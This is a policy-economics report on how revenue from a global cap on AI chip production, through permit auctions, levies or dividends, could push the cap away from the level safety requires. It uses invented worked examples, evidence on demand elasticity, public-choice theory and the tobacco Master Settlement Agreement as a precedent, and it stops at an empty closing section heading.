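# How dependence on AI chip revenue could distort a global limit on AI chips

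## What is a cap on AI chips, and who would come to depend on the money it creates?

AI chips are processors built to do the large amount of arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Governments that wanted to slow AI development would find these chips convenient to control because very few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the advanced logic chips at their core. That manufacturing relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, ASML, makes. An agreement among a few states could therefore cover most of the world's production.

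A chip cap is a legal limit on how many AI chips companies may make in a year. Supporters argue that computing power drives AI capability, so fewer chips leave less capacity for dangerous training runs and less hardware for inspectors to track. Opponents argue that the same chips also do useful and harmless work. The safety-based cap is the level that best balances the risks of more chips against their benefits, ignoring any money the authority collects. But a cap also creates money, often a great deal of it. The revenue-maximising cap is the level at which the authority collects the most, and it may differ from the safety-based cap.

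### How a ceiling turns into income

A cap binds when it is lower than the number of chips that companies would otherwise make. The price then rises until demand falls to match the capped supply. Normally, a price far above cost would draw in more production, which would bring the price back down. A binding cap makes that extra production illegal, so the price stays above cost.

Some invented round numbers make this concrete. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, the cap is two million chips a year, and buyers will take exactly two million at $40,000 each. Every chip then sells for $30,000 more than it cost, and the gap over the whole year comes to $60 billion. This sum is the scarcity rent: the difference between what a capped chip sells for and what it costs to make, times the number sold. If *Q* is the number of chips, *P*(*Q*) the price at which buyers will take that many and *c* the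 cost of making one, the rent is (*P*(*Q*) − *c*) × *Q*. (The price in the example is not outlandish. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip, at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 apiece.)

Somebody receives this money whether or not the law mentions it. If governments give away production rights, the companies that hold them keep the rent as profit. A government or international agency that wants the money has two obvious ways to get it.

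The first is a permit auction. The authority issues two million permits, each good for one chip, and sells them to the highest bidders. A company that can make a chip for $10,000 and sell it for $40,000 would pay up to $30,000 for a permit. If enough companies bid, the permit price climbs close to that figure, and nearly all of the $60 billion goes to the authority. Bidding might be weak in a market where one company designs most of the chips, but opening the auction to the companies that buy chips would help by adding bidders.

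The alternative is a levy, a fixed charge on each chip sold. At $12,000 a chip, the authority collects $24 billion and the remaining $36 billion stays with the industry. A levy is simpler to run, and it ties revenue directly to the number of chips sold. If the cap is lowered by a fifth and the charge stays the same, revenue falls by a fifth.

Auction income is less predictable. If the cap is cut from 2 million chips to 1.6 million, the price might rise to $50,000, which would increase the rent to $64 billion, or only to $45,000, which would reduce it to $56 billion. The outcome depends on how readily buyers drop out as chips get more expensive. An authority funded by a levy always has a reason to want more chips, while one funded by auctions might want more or fewer. A halt, meaning a cap of zero for a set time or until certain conditions are met, raises no money under either method.

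### What people have proposed

The published proposals limit different things, and only some of them would generate scarcity rents at all.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Systems above 10^21 FLOP but below the ban would face regulation. The cap applies to training computation and would not limit how many chips companies could buy, though banning the largest training runs would, if anything, reduce demand for chips. An international agency, which the parties would negotiate later, would adjust the threshold and could lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty's article on the agency does not settle how to fund it.

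The agreement by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates the agreement's publication to November 2025. It has the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling on training, but it regulates hardware much more closely. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and inspectors would track each new chip from fabrication to installation. Sales to non-members would be presumptively denied, but those within and between member states would be presumptively approved, so the agreement would usually monitor chips rather than ration them.

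Article VI of the agreement does, however, let its Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, limit total annual production of AI chips. The limits would aim to stop a country from stockpiling enough hardware to race for superintelligence soon after quitting the agreement, while leaving room for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, did not include this power. It was published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues also discuss a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible.

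Neither version funds its agency from chip sales. The earlier draft draws on contributions from all member states, on a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses, while the later draft relies on assessed contributions from members of the Executive Council. These arrangements are a reasonable starting point for an insulating rule, meaning a rule intended to stop an authority's income from influencing where it sets the cap. But if the production limit in Article VI ever constrained production, it would create a rent, which would go to the chip companies by default because the article attaches no auction or levy to the limit.

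*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a chip cap in the full sense. It proposes ceilings on the global output of high-performance chips. Countries or blocs would allocate production quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". Companies would need licences, and governments could adjust the quotas as risk assessments, demand, stockpiles and geopolitical conditions changed.

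Al Ramiah and colleagues cite three precedents for their quotas. The first is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled substances, including opioids, based on estimates of legitimate use. The second is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, whose coordination Al Ramiah and colleagues describe as balancing output with "strategic and economic priorities". This description understates the role of revenue, since OPEC's members depend heavily on oil income and set production targets with the price of oil in mind. The third is the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less in order to raise prices. So two of the three precedents restricted supply to increase producers' income. They may still be useful models of how to run a quota, but they are poor models of how to choose one for safety. Al Ramiah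 and colleagues name no recipient for the rents in the section that sets out the quotas, and since manufacturers would hold the quotas, the money would again go to them by default.

In one proposal, the public gets the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and computing hardware. Governments auction permits, which companies may trade freely, and distribute the revenue to the public as a universal "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likens the scheme to a tax on capital combined with a basic income that rises and falls with permit revenue. It also argues that evasion is harder if governments charge before anyone builds the hardware.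 *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a related idea, a yearly limit on the computation that companies use to run models for consumers, with tradable allowances. Companies would receive the rent under that scheme, and the paper presents allowances as a new source of revenue for smaller ones.

As far as this literature shows, no chip cap is in force and no governments are negotiating one. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) still treated limits on frontier AI as proposals and assumed that states would be willing to negotiate them. Who should receive the rents is therefore still undecided, and now is probably the best time to ask, because nobody yet has an income to defend.

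### Who would have something to lose

In this report, a chip-rent fund is any fund or agency whose income comes from scarcity rents on AI chips. If an agreement collected those rents and paid them into such a fund, several groups would soon have a stake in the level of the cap.

The agency's own staff would depend on the money if permit sales paid their salaries. Any change in the cap that lowered revenue would then threaten jobs and budgets. A halt would be the worst case, because it would end the income but not all of the work. Scher and colleagues point out that even a total ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring of the factories. Staff would also have something to lose if governments lifted the cap altogether, as there would be less need for an agency. Funding the agency through assessed contributions would protect staff from a fall in permit revenue, but not from the cap being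 lifted.

Member states that receive a share of the rents would lose budget revenue. A state with no chip industry of its own may have signed mainly for the payment, so a change that cut it would also weaken the case for staying in. A state that hosts chipmakers may gain taxes and jobs from higher output, even where a tighter cap would raise more at auction.

The programmes that the money supports could also come to depend on it. Legislatures often earmark revenue, reserving it by law for a named purpose, which here could be safety research, help for displaced workers or a dividend. The people who run or benefit from these programmes would have no formal say over the cap, but they would have strong reason to lobby those who do. A universal dividend would give the most people this incentive. In Plan A, the payment follows permit revenue, so any change to the cap that lowered revenue would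 also lower every household's payment.

A government that wants the permit revenue early could securitise it, which means selling investors the right to the future income in return for cash now. The investors would lose money if the cap changed and revenue fell short of the forecast, so they would want promises about the cap before paying. A government that sold the income outright would not bear that loss unless it had guaranteed the payments. But it would still face angry investors, and perhaps a lawsuit, if it tightened the cap for safety reasons.

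These interests may push in different directions. Finke, who studies how an agreement to limit AI should end, expects companies with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. He adds that an actor may spend resources on keeping an agreement in place after safe development has become possible. Finke does not discuss chip rents, but they could motivate either effort. He surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (the problems of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), but leave the details open. Vague rules leave plenty of room for pressure from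 these interests, because those who decide have to use judgement, and a large income can influence judgement even when everyone acts in good faith.

### Receiving money and depending on it

Recipients of chip money will not necessarily all bend the cap to protect it, because some depend on it more than others. Suppose two member states each receive $3 billion a year. One puts the money into a savings fund and plans its budget as if the payment did not exist. The other uses it to pay nurses. If the payments stop, the first state saves less, while the second has to dismiss nurses, raise taxes or borrow. Only the second is fiscally dependent, meaning that losing an income stream would force cuts that the decision-maker wants to avoid. Both would presumably rather have the money than not, but the second is under much more pressure to keep it.

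The size of the payment therefore matters less than its share of the budget, how easily other revenue could replace it, and how firmly the recipient has committed it. A government can also become dependent without intending to. Permit prices would follow demand for AI, and a government that hires permanent staff after one very good auction will rely on the next one to keep paying them. If demand then weakens, the government may look for a cap that restores the revenue, even though the risk has not changed.

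Dependence on chip revenue distorts a cap only if the dependent party can influence the decision. A research institute funded entirely by chip money but with no say over the cap can do little more than complain and lobby. A member of the Executive Council in the MIRI agreement would have far more influence. The council acts by consensus, so once a production limit was in place, a single dependent member could keep it at the level that paid best by declining to agree to a new one.

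Giving people a financial stake in a chip cap still has some merit. The cap would have powerful opponents from the start, including companies that want more chips and states that fear falling behind, and people who receive the rents would have a reason to support it. Scher and colleagues already count continued access to chips as an incentive for countries to join their agreement, and cash payments might work similarly. But these supporters would want a cap that pays them, so they would be much less reliable allies if the evidence came to favour a halt.

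## Which cap raises the most money, and how far is it from the safe one?

A chip cap produces the most scarcity rent, meaning revenue above production cost, at some intermediate level. A very tight cap makes each chip expensive but leaves few to sell, while a very loose one lowers the price almost to the cost of production. The level that maximizes the rent depends on what buyers will pay and what chips cost to make. It doesn't depend on how dangerous a given number of chips would be, so it would match the safety-based cap only by coincidence.

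### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Let *Q* be the number of chips, in millions, that the cap allows each year. Suppose buyers will take *Q* million chips at a price of 100 − 5*Q* thousand dollars, so that each extra million lowers the price by $5,000. A chip costs $20,000 to make. The rent on each chip is then 80 − 5*Q* thousand dollars, and the total rent, in billions of dollars a year, is

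(80 − 5*Q*) × *Q*

Without a cap, competing chipmakers would expand output until the price fell to cost, at 16 million chips, leaving no rent. A cap of 12 million raises the price to $40,000 and creates a rent of $240 billion. At 8 million, the price is $60,000 and the rent reaches its maximum of $320 billion. A cap of 4 million raises the price to $80,000, but so few chips are sold that the rent falls back to $240 billion.

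Suppose a chip-rent fund auctions the permits and the safety-based cap is 4 million chips a year. Doubling the cap to 8 million would earn the fund another $80 billion a year, so it has a reason to want more chips than is safe. If the safety-based cap is 12 million, the fund would gain the same $80 billion from a cut to 8 million. It would then have a reason to want a cap that is too tight, and the cut would deny buyers 4 million chips a year whose benefits outweigh their risks.

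### When loosening the cap pays

When the authority allows one more chip, it gains the rent on that chip but loses some rent on every other chip, because the price falls slightly. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. Economists call demand elastic if ε is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

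If *P* is the price and *c* the cost of making a chip, loosening the cap raises the rent when

ε > *P* / (*P* − *c*)

One more chip changes the rent by (*P* − *c*) + *Q* × d*P*/d*Q*. By the definition of elasticity, the second term is −*P*/ε, so the sum is positive exactly when ε is greater than *P*/(*P* − *c*). In the example, at a cap of 4 million, ε is 4 and the ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, so loosening the cap raises the rent. At 12 million, ε is only 0.67 and the ratio is 2, so tightening raises the rent. At 8 million, both equal 1.5.

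The right-hand side is always above one because chips cost something to make, so wherever demand is inelastic, a tighter cap brings in more money. When the price is close to cost, the right-hand side is very large, so the first cuts from a competitive, uncapped market always create revenue. A chip-rent fund would therefore support the early stages of tightening and resist only later.

The revenue-maximising cap depends on the shape of demand. When demand is a straight line, as in the example, it is always half of uncapped output. If the elasticity were instead the same at every price, and above one, it would be a fraction (1 − 1/ε)^ε of uncapped output. This fraction is a quarter when ε is 2 and about 12 percent when ε is 1.2, and it never exceeds 37 percent. With a constant elasticity below one, revenue would have no peak, because every cut would raise the rent until the cap reached zero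 and the rent vanished. (Real demand can't behave like this all the way to zero, since buyers eventually run out of money.) With either shape of demand, a fund would want a looser cap than the safe one only if safety called for cutting output by at least half. If safety required only slower growth in production, the fund would be tempted to favour a tighter cap than safety required.

The example assumes that chipmakers compete, but one company designs most AI chips. A pure monopolist would hold output at 8 million without any law, because that level maximises its profit. Any cap that had an effect would then be below 8 million, and the fund could only gain from loosening it. The real market is probably somewhere between competition and monopoly. The more market power chipmakers already have, the sooner tightening the cap would start to reduce the authority's revenue.

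### How the authority charges for chips

Under an auction, the authority's interest follows the rent up to 8 million chips and down again. Other ways of charging produce different incentives.

A per-chip levy of $20,000 brings in $80 billion at a cap of 4 million, $160 billion at 8 million and $240 billion at 12 million. Beyond that, buyers would pay less than $40,000 a chip, which does not cover the cost and the levy together, so chipmakers would stop at 12 million whatever the cap allowed. Up to that point, every extra chip earns the authority money. (Tobacco companies pay American states on much this basis, with payments that follow cigarette sales.)

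The authority could also take a percentage of the price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a percentage tax on purchases of computing may suit data centres better than a charge per hour, because some computing is worth more than the rest. A 20 percent sales tax on capped chips would raise the most, $100 billion, at a cap of 10 million chips. Revenue from a sales tax depends on total spending, not production costs, so loosening the cap raises more revenue whenever demand is elastic.

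Finally, the chipmakers could together owe a fixed $100 billion a year. The rent covers this sum at any cap between about 1.4 million and 14.6 million chips, so within that range the authority would collect the same amount and have no financial reason to prefer one cap to another. The chipmakers would keep any rent above $100 billion, though, so they would still want a cap of 8 million and could lobby for it.

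| Cap (millions of chips) | Price per chip | Auction | $20,000 levy | 20% sales tax | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halt) | no sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $80,000 | 240 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | $60,000 | 320 | 160 | 96 | 100 |
| 12 | $40,000 | 240 | 240 | 96 | 100 |

*Invented example. Revenue in billions of dollars a year.*

In a halt even the fixed charge brings in nothing, because there is no rent from which to pay it.

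### When money is one consideration among several

Few officials would ignore safety altogether. To model a more ordinary case, suppose the safety-based cap is 4 million and that missing it costs society 10(*Q* − 4)² billion dollars a year. Being a million chips away costs $10 billion, and being two million away costs $40 billion. The authority auctions permits and picks the cap that maximises

λ × rent − 10(*Q* − 4)²

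where λ is the weight that it gives to a dollar of revenue compared with a dollar of harm. The best choice is *Q* = (8 + 8λ)/(2 + λ). If λ is zero, the authority chooses 4 million. If λ is 0.25, it chooses 4.44 million, and if λ is 1, it chooses 5.33 million. Only as λ becomes very large does the cap approach 8 million.

With λ at 0.25, the authority collects about $17 billion more than at the safe cap and causes about $2 billion of harm. Because 4 million chips is the safest cap, harm grows slowly at first as the cap rises above it, while revenue rises immediately, by about $40 billion per million chips. Even a small weight on revenue will therefore raise the cap, and the officials responsible could honestly say that the added risk was minor.

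The distortion depends on how fast revenue changes near the safe cap, not on the total collected. A levy of $20,000 per chip raises only $20 billion more for each million chips added to the cap, so it distorts the decision less than the auction does. Under the levy, the authority would choose a cap of 4.25 million chips with λ at 0.25 and 5 million with λ at 1. Under the fixed charge, it would stay at 4 million.

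The chosen cap also depends on how steeply harm rises as the cap moves away from the safe one. If straying from the safe cap did ten times as much harm, an authority with λ at 1 would choose 4.19 million instead of 5.33 million. Evidence of a sharp danger threshold would therefore help a lot to keep the cap close to the safe one. For AI chips, experts disagree widely about how much risk an extra million would add. An official who hears that the right answer might be 3 million or 6 million has little reason to think that 5 million does much harm, so revenue can influence the choice more.

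### How demand for computing responds to price

Direct evidence on the demand for AI chips is thin. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) knew of no price elasticity estimate for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic chips do when running AI models. The nearest figures they found are for rented cloud computers. In *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, Jiang, Lee and Zomaya put the elasticity for Amazon's cloud service at 1.2 in 2013. They also studied companies buying servers outright, which is closer to buying chips, and found those purchases extremely inelastic. More recent work on cloud rental gives averages of 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of machines, and about 0.5 in another setting.

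Other evidence concerns tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. They compared companies that host the same open-source model at different prices and estimated price elasticities of 1.08 to 1.11. But customers can switch between hosts, and Demirer and colleagues expect demand for AI as a whole to respond much less to price. A chip cap would raise costs for every host at once, so the relevant elasticity is the one for AI as a whole, which is unmeasured.

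OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold when they were heavily discounted in the summer of 2026. Luna cost a tenth of its original price for most of that period, so customers were spending more on it in total. Demand for these two models therefore seems very elastic, but about three quarters of their gain in market share came from other companies' models. Such switching is weak evidence of how much computing people would give up if all of it became more expensive.

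Flight (2026), writing for the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues in *Elastic Expectations* that demand is elastic across the whole market. He reports that token prices fell 40 percent from the end of June to mid-August 2026, while AI spending per employee rose in July by 49 percent among the top 1 percent of firms by that measure and by 9 percent at the median firm. Flight calls the evidence tentative and the data poor. The larger problem is that spending can also rise because firms find new uses for AI, whatever its price. Rental prices show how quickly demand can grow on its own. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, and attributes the rise to a surge in demand.

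Some modellers assume an elasticity instead of estimating it. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses a range of 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, on the grounds that computing and electricity make up a small share of the value of AI services. That reasoning applies even more strongly to chips, which are only part of the cost of computing. A 10 percent rise in chip prices raises the cost of running a model by less than 10 percent, so buyers should react less to it than to an equal rise in the price of computing, unless they can do the same work on fewer chips.

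On balance, this evidence suggests that demand near current prices is inelastic, or close to it. If so, tightening a moderate cap would raise more money, and an auction-funded authority would favour doing so. But a severe cap would drive prices far above those in these studies. Hull and Sattath note that elasticity changes along a straight-line demand curve. In the worked example, it rises from 0.25 with no cap to 4 at a cap of 4 million. Estimates from today's market therefore cannot show whether tightening a severe cap would raise or lower revenue.

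Demirer and colleagues point out that firms need time to decide whether and how far to use AI, so demand may respond more over years than over weeks. An authority that tightened the cap might raise a lot of money at several auctions before buyers adapted, and it could already have committed that money by the time revenue fell.

### When demand grows and the safe cap falls

The revenue-maximising cap rises when buyers want more chips. The safety-based cap may fall over the same period, because better algorithms let developers build a dangerous system with less hardware. Suppose demand in the example rises to 140 − 5*Q while the safe cap falls from 4 million chips to 3 million. The revenue-maximising cap rises from 8 million to 12 million, so the gap between the two caps grows from 4 million chips to 9 million. The revenue the fund forgoes each year by staying at the safe cap grows from $80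 billion to $405 billion, because the rent is now $315 billion at 3 million chips and $720 billion at 12 million.

If an authority cared only partly about money, the distortion would be hard to detect. With the same penalty for missing the safe cap and λ at 0.25, the authority would lower its cap from 4.44 million to 4 million. Observers would see it tighten the cap in response to new risks, but the cap would have gone from 0.44 million above the safe level to 1 million above it. With λ at 1, the authority would raise the cap from 5.33 million to 6 million even though the danger had grown.

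A fall from 4 million to 3 million is small compared with published estimates of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that the training computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) matched newer models to older ones of equal ability and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper calls the method quite unreliable. If danger depended only on the capability that a year's new chips could produce, even a twofold gain would cut the safe cap from 4 million to 2 million in a year. Real caps would not track algorithmic progress this exactly, and progress in safety research could raise them.

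The gains may also be smaller for developers with little hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency improvements depend heavily on scale. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier estimate. The safe cap could therefore fall more slowly if the cap kept training runs small. But 10^16 FLOP is tiny compared with the largest runs, which have probably exceeded 10^26, so a cap that still allowed millions of new chips would leave room for runs large enough to benefit from fast algorithmic progress.

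Better algorithms can also raise or lower demand for chips. They make AI services cheaper, and if customers then use much more AI, demand for chips rises. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If customers use only a little more AI, demand for chips falls. If demand in the example had fallen to 60 − 5*Q*, the revenue-maximising cap would have dropped to 4 million, only one million above the safe level. The rise in rental prices up to March 2026 suggests that demand was growing, at least over that period.

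The safe cap would keep moving, so someone would have to revise the limit often. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend frequent revision for limits on training runs. Regulators would regularly convene an expert panel, and could adjust the limit when a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. Frequent reviews make sense for safety, but each one would also give people who depend on the revenue a chance to argue for a looser cap.

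### Chips that last for years

The example treats each year separately, as if chips lasted only one year. But buyers use them for several years, so the price they will pay depends on how many more chips will come onto the market in that time.

Suppose a chip lasts two years and a buyer offers $80,000 because it should earn $40,000 in each. After selling this year's permits, the fund can sell many more next year. If the extra chips cut second-year earnings to $25,000, the chip is worth only $65,000. A buyer who expects this will pay $45,000 for the permit instead of $60,000, so the fund loses $60 billion on 4 million permits. The economist Ronald Coase described this problem in 1972. A monopolist selling something durable competes with its own future sales, and buyers who foresee those sales refuse to pay the full monopoly price.

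Unless a fund commits to not loosening the cap, it will be tempted each year to sell a few more permits, because the resulting loss falls on companies that have already bought their chips. The fund could earn more by making that commitment, so it has a financial reason to want rules that are hard to relax. Such rules would help while the danger is growing but do harm once it has passed.

Those companies have the opposite interest, because a tighter cap makes their existing chips scarcer and more valuable. A halt would raise the chips' value the most, while the fund would lose all its income. Some of the strongest support for a halt might therefore come from companies that already own large data centres, which would be a reason to examine their arguments carefully.

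### Halts, and caps that outlive their purpose

A halt also looks worse to a fund because chips last for years. If they work for five years and the cap has been 4 million a year for some time, about 20 million are in use. A one-year halt would remove all of that year's revenue at once, but the safety benefit would build up slowly, as old chips wore out and the number in use fell by a fifth.

In the worked example, the rent per chip is also highest just above zero, where it approaches $80,000. Suppose the safety-based cap is zero, with harm of 10*Q*² billion dollars a year. An authority with λ at 0.25 would allow about 890,000 chips and collect $67 billion. With λ at 1, it would allow 2.7 million. This harm function is probably too mild, since people who call for a halt usually fear a catastrophe, not harm that rises smoothly. An official who shared that fear would stop production, whatever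 the revenue. The figures apply to an official who is unsure and can describe a very low cap as nearly a halt.

A short halt may only delay some of the revenue it appears to destroy, because buyers who could not get chips this year may bid more next year. A fund that depended on chip revenue and had no savings could not wait for that money. If nobody knew when the halt would end, no lender would treat the delayed revenue as secure.

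The reverse problem arises if the danger passes. Suppose researchers learn to make AI systems reliably safe, so the safety-based cap rises to 16 million, the level at which it no longer restricts anyone. Permits would become worthless, and an authority funded by auctioning them would lose all its income. Finke warns that some actors may work to keep an agreement in place after safe development becomes possible, and this authority would have a financial reason to do so.

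Based on the demand curve, keeping such a cap would cost buyers and society 2.5(16 − *Q*)² billion dollars a year, which is the value of the missing chips above what they cost to make. Leaving the cap at 8 million would waste $160 billion a year to collect $320 billion. An authority that gave revenue a weight of λ = 0.25 against this loss would keep the cap at 13.3 million, and at λ = 1 it would keep it at 10.7 million. Neither figure would look absurd to the public. The authority could call the cap a precaution, because some uncertainty would nearly always remain to support the claim.

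A levy, by contrast, would raise more money without a cap, provided the charge continued. At $20,000 per chip, removing a cap of 4 million chips would increase sales to 12 million and triple revenue from $80 billion to $240 billion. An authority funded by the levy would therefore have no financial reason to keep an unnecessary cap, but it would have a strong one to declare the danger over too soon.

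### Would an authority really chase the money?

These results all depend on λ, the weight decision-makers give to revenue. Two theories from the economics of government imply that λ can be high.

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modelled government as a "Leviathan" that collects as much revenue as its constitution permits and spends the surplus on its own purposes. They argued that people who write constitutions should prepare for such governments, though they did not claim that every government behaves this way. In the worked example, a Leviathan would choose an auction and a cap of 8 million, whatever the risk.

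Brennan and Buchanan thought that competition between jurisdictions would restrain such a government, since people and businesses can move to escape high taxes. A global chip cap would deliberately remove this restraint, because it works only if buyers cannot get extra chips elsewhere. They also saw value in funding a public service by taxing something people use with it. For example, a government that funds roads from petrol taxes has a reason to build good ones, since better roads lead people to drive more and buy more petrol. A chip levy would likewise give the authority a reason to promote the use of AI chips, even though the agreement is meant to limit them.

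Critics of the theory reply that elections restrain governments and that most governments collect much less than they could. The evidence for its predictions is also weak. If competition restrains Leviathan, more decentralised countries should have smaller governments, but Wallace Oates found no clear relationship when he tested this in 1985, and later studies disagree. Elections are less reassuring when a chip cap pays a dividend, because voters who receive the money might themselves prefer 8 million chips to 4 million, and a responsive government would then chase revenue on their behalf.

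William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a public agency tries to enlarge its budget, since pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with it. The legislature knows how much it values the agency's work but not what the work costs, so the agency can offer only one large package. It can expand until the total cost equals the total benefit. In Niskanen's simplest case, the agency does up to twice as much as it should.

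An agency of this kind would want the cap that made its work look most valuable, which might not be the cap that raised the most revenue. That might mean more chips to inspect, or a tighter limit with more smuggling to catch. The agency would also dislike lifting the cap, even if assessed contributions paid its whole budget.

Niskanen's theory has also attracted serious objections. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials care less about the whole budget than about the part they can spend freely, and Niskanen later largely accepted this. Patrick Dunleavy suggested that senior officials often prefer a small office with interesting work and access to ministers, and are happy to hand large routine operations to someone else. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out that legislatures can also set the terms, by hiding what they are willing to pay and demanding to see the cost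 of smaller programmes.

This last objection is strong for a chip cap, because a council of member states would probably make the decision and could refuse what the agency proposed. But the council would rely on the same agency to count the chips, report violations and judge whether the danger had passed. Agency staff who wanted the cap to continue could influence the council's vote through the assessment they wrote for it.

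## What did tobacco settlement money do to American states?

American states have taxed cigarettes for decades. Since 1999, most of them have also received yearly settlement payments from tobacco companies, which shrink when cigarette sales fall. These states also run anti-smoking campaigns and decide where people may smoke, so they earn money from a product they are trying to discourage. Because the settlement money arrived suddenly and on published terms, economists have been able to measure some of its effects.

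### Payments that follow cigarette sales

In the mid-1990s more than 40 states sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas reached their own settlements. A national deal failed in Congress in June 1998, and on 23 November the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* describes as a "much watered-down" version of that deal. The states dropped their claims, and in return the four largest companies accepted limits on advertising and promised yearly payments without end, which experts expected to exceed $200 billion over the first 25 years.

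The legal scholar Haile, in *Sin Taxes*, sets out how the payments work. Each year has a base amount, which rose in steps from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018. If the companies ship fewer cigarettes than they did in 1997, when they shipped about 476 billion, the payment falls by

base amount × 0.98 × (1 − actual volume / 1997 volume)

A 10 percent fall in shipments therefore cuts a $9 billion payment by $882 million. Each pack of 20 adds about 37 cents, before inflation, to what the states receive, much like the per-chip levy in the worked example. The companies passed the cost on to smokers, and the average price of a premium pack rose from $2.29 in 1998 to $3.05 in 1999.

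A second adjustment raises the payments each year by 3 percent or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher. Cigarette consumption fell by an average of 3.37 percent a year from 1998 to 2010, according to *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending* (Johnson, Kioko and Abbas, 2013), so the two adjustments largely offset each other. The 46 states' income therefore looked steady in cash terms, at $6.3 billion in 2001 and $6.0 billion in 2012. But by 2012 they had received about $85 billion in total, much less than the $110 billion they had expected.

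Haile argues that the volume formula gives states a strong incentive to protect cigarette sales. The incentive is strong for the states as a group but much weaker for any one state, because the formula uses national shipments and each state gets a fixed share of the total, about 2.1 percent on average. When a smoker in a state with an average share buys one fewer pack, the states' combined payments fall by 37 cents, but that state loses less than one cent. Even New York, which has one of the two largest shares, loses less than five cents when a smoker there does the same.

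A state's own cigarette tax gave an average state a reason to value sales roughly 50 times stronger than the settlement did. The tax averaged about 40 cents a pack between 1990 and 2002 in the data from Sloan and Trogdon's *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, and a state loses all of it when it loses a sale. An authority that set a global chip cap and kept all the rent would not share its losses as states do under the settlement, so the settlement's effect on individual states may understate the pressure on such an authority.

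### The threefold penalty

The agreement also protects the companies that signed it. When it took effect, they and the smaller firms that joined later had about 99.6 percent of the American market. They feared that other manufacturers, which owed the states nothing, would undercut them. For each percentage point of market share the signatories lose beyond the first two, their payments can fall by 3 percent, so a seven-point loss can cut them by 15 percent. The rate is lower for losses above 16.66 percent. The reduction applies only if the signatories are shipping fewer cigarettes than in 1997 and a firm of economists finds that the agreement was a significant factor in the lost share.

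A state can escape the penalty by showing that it diligently enforced a law requiring non-signatories to pay comparable sums into escrow. Its part of the penalty then passes to the states that cannot show this. In Haile's example, the year's payments are $8 billion and the penalty is 15 percent, or $1.2 billion. New York normally gets 12.76 percent of the payments, about $1.02 billion. If it is the only state that failed to enforce its law, the whole penalty falls on New York and it receives nothing. The agreement does not settle whether the remaining $179 million of the penalty would carry over to the next year.

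By 2009 the companies were claiming up to $5.3 billion under this penalty for the years 2003 to 2008. In 2013 arbitrators ruled that six states had not diligently enforced their laws in 2003.

Unlike the volume formula, the penalty can cost a single state its whole payment, so each state has a strong reason to crack down on cheap cigarettes from outside the agreement. This raises prices and probably reduces smoking. Financial dependence can therefore push a government towards stricter enforcement when competitors outside the agreement threaten its income. For the same reason, members of a chip agreement who shared its revenue might be keen to stop smuggling.

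### Where the money went

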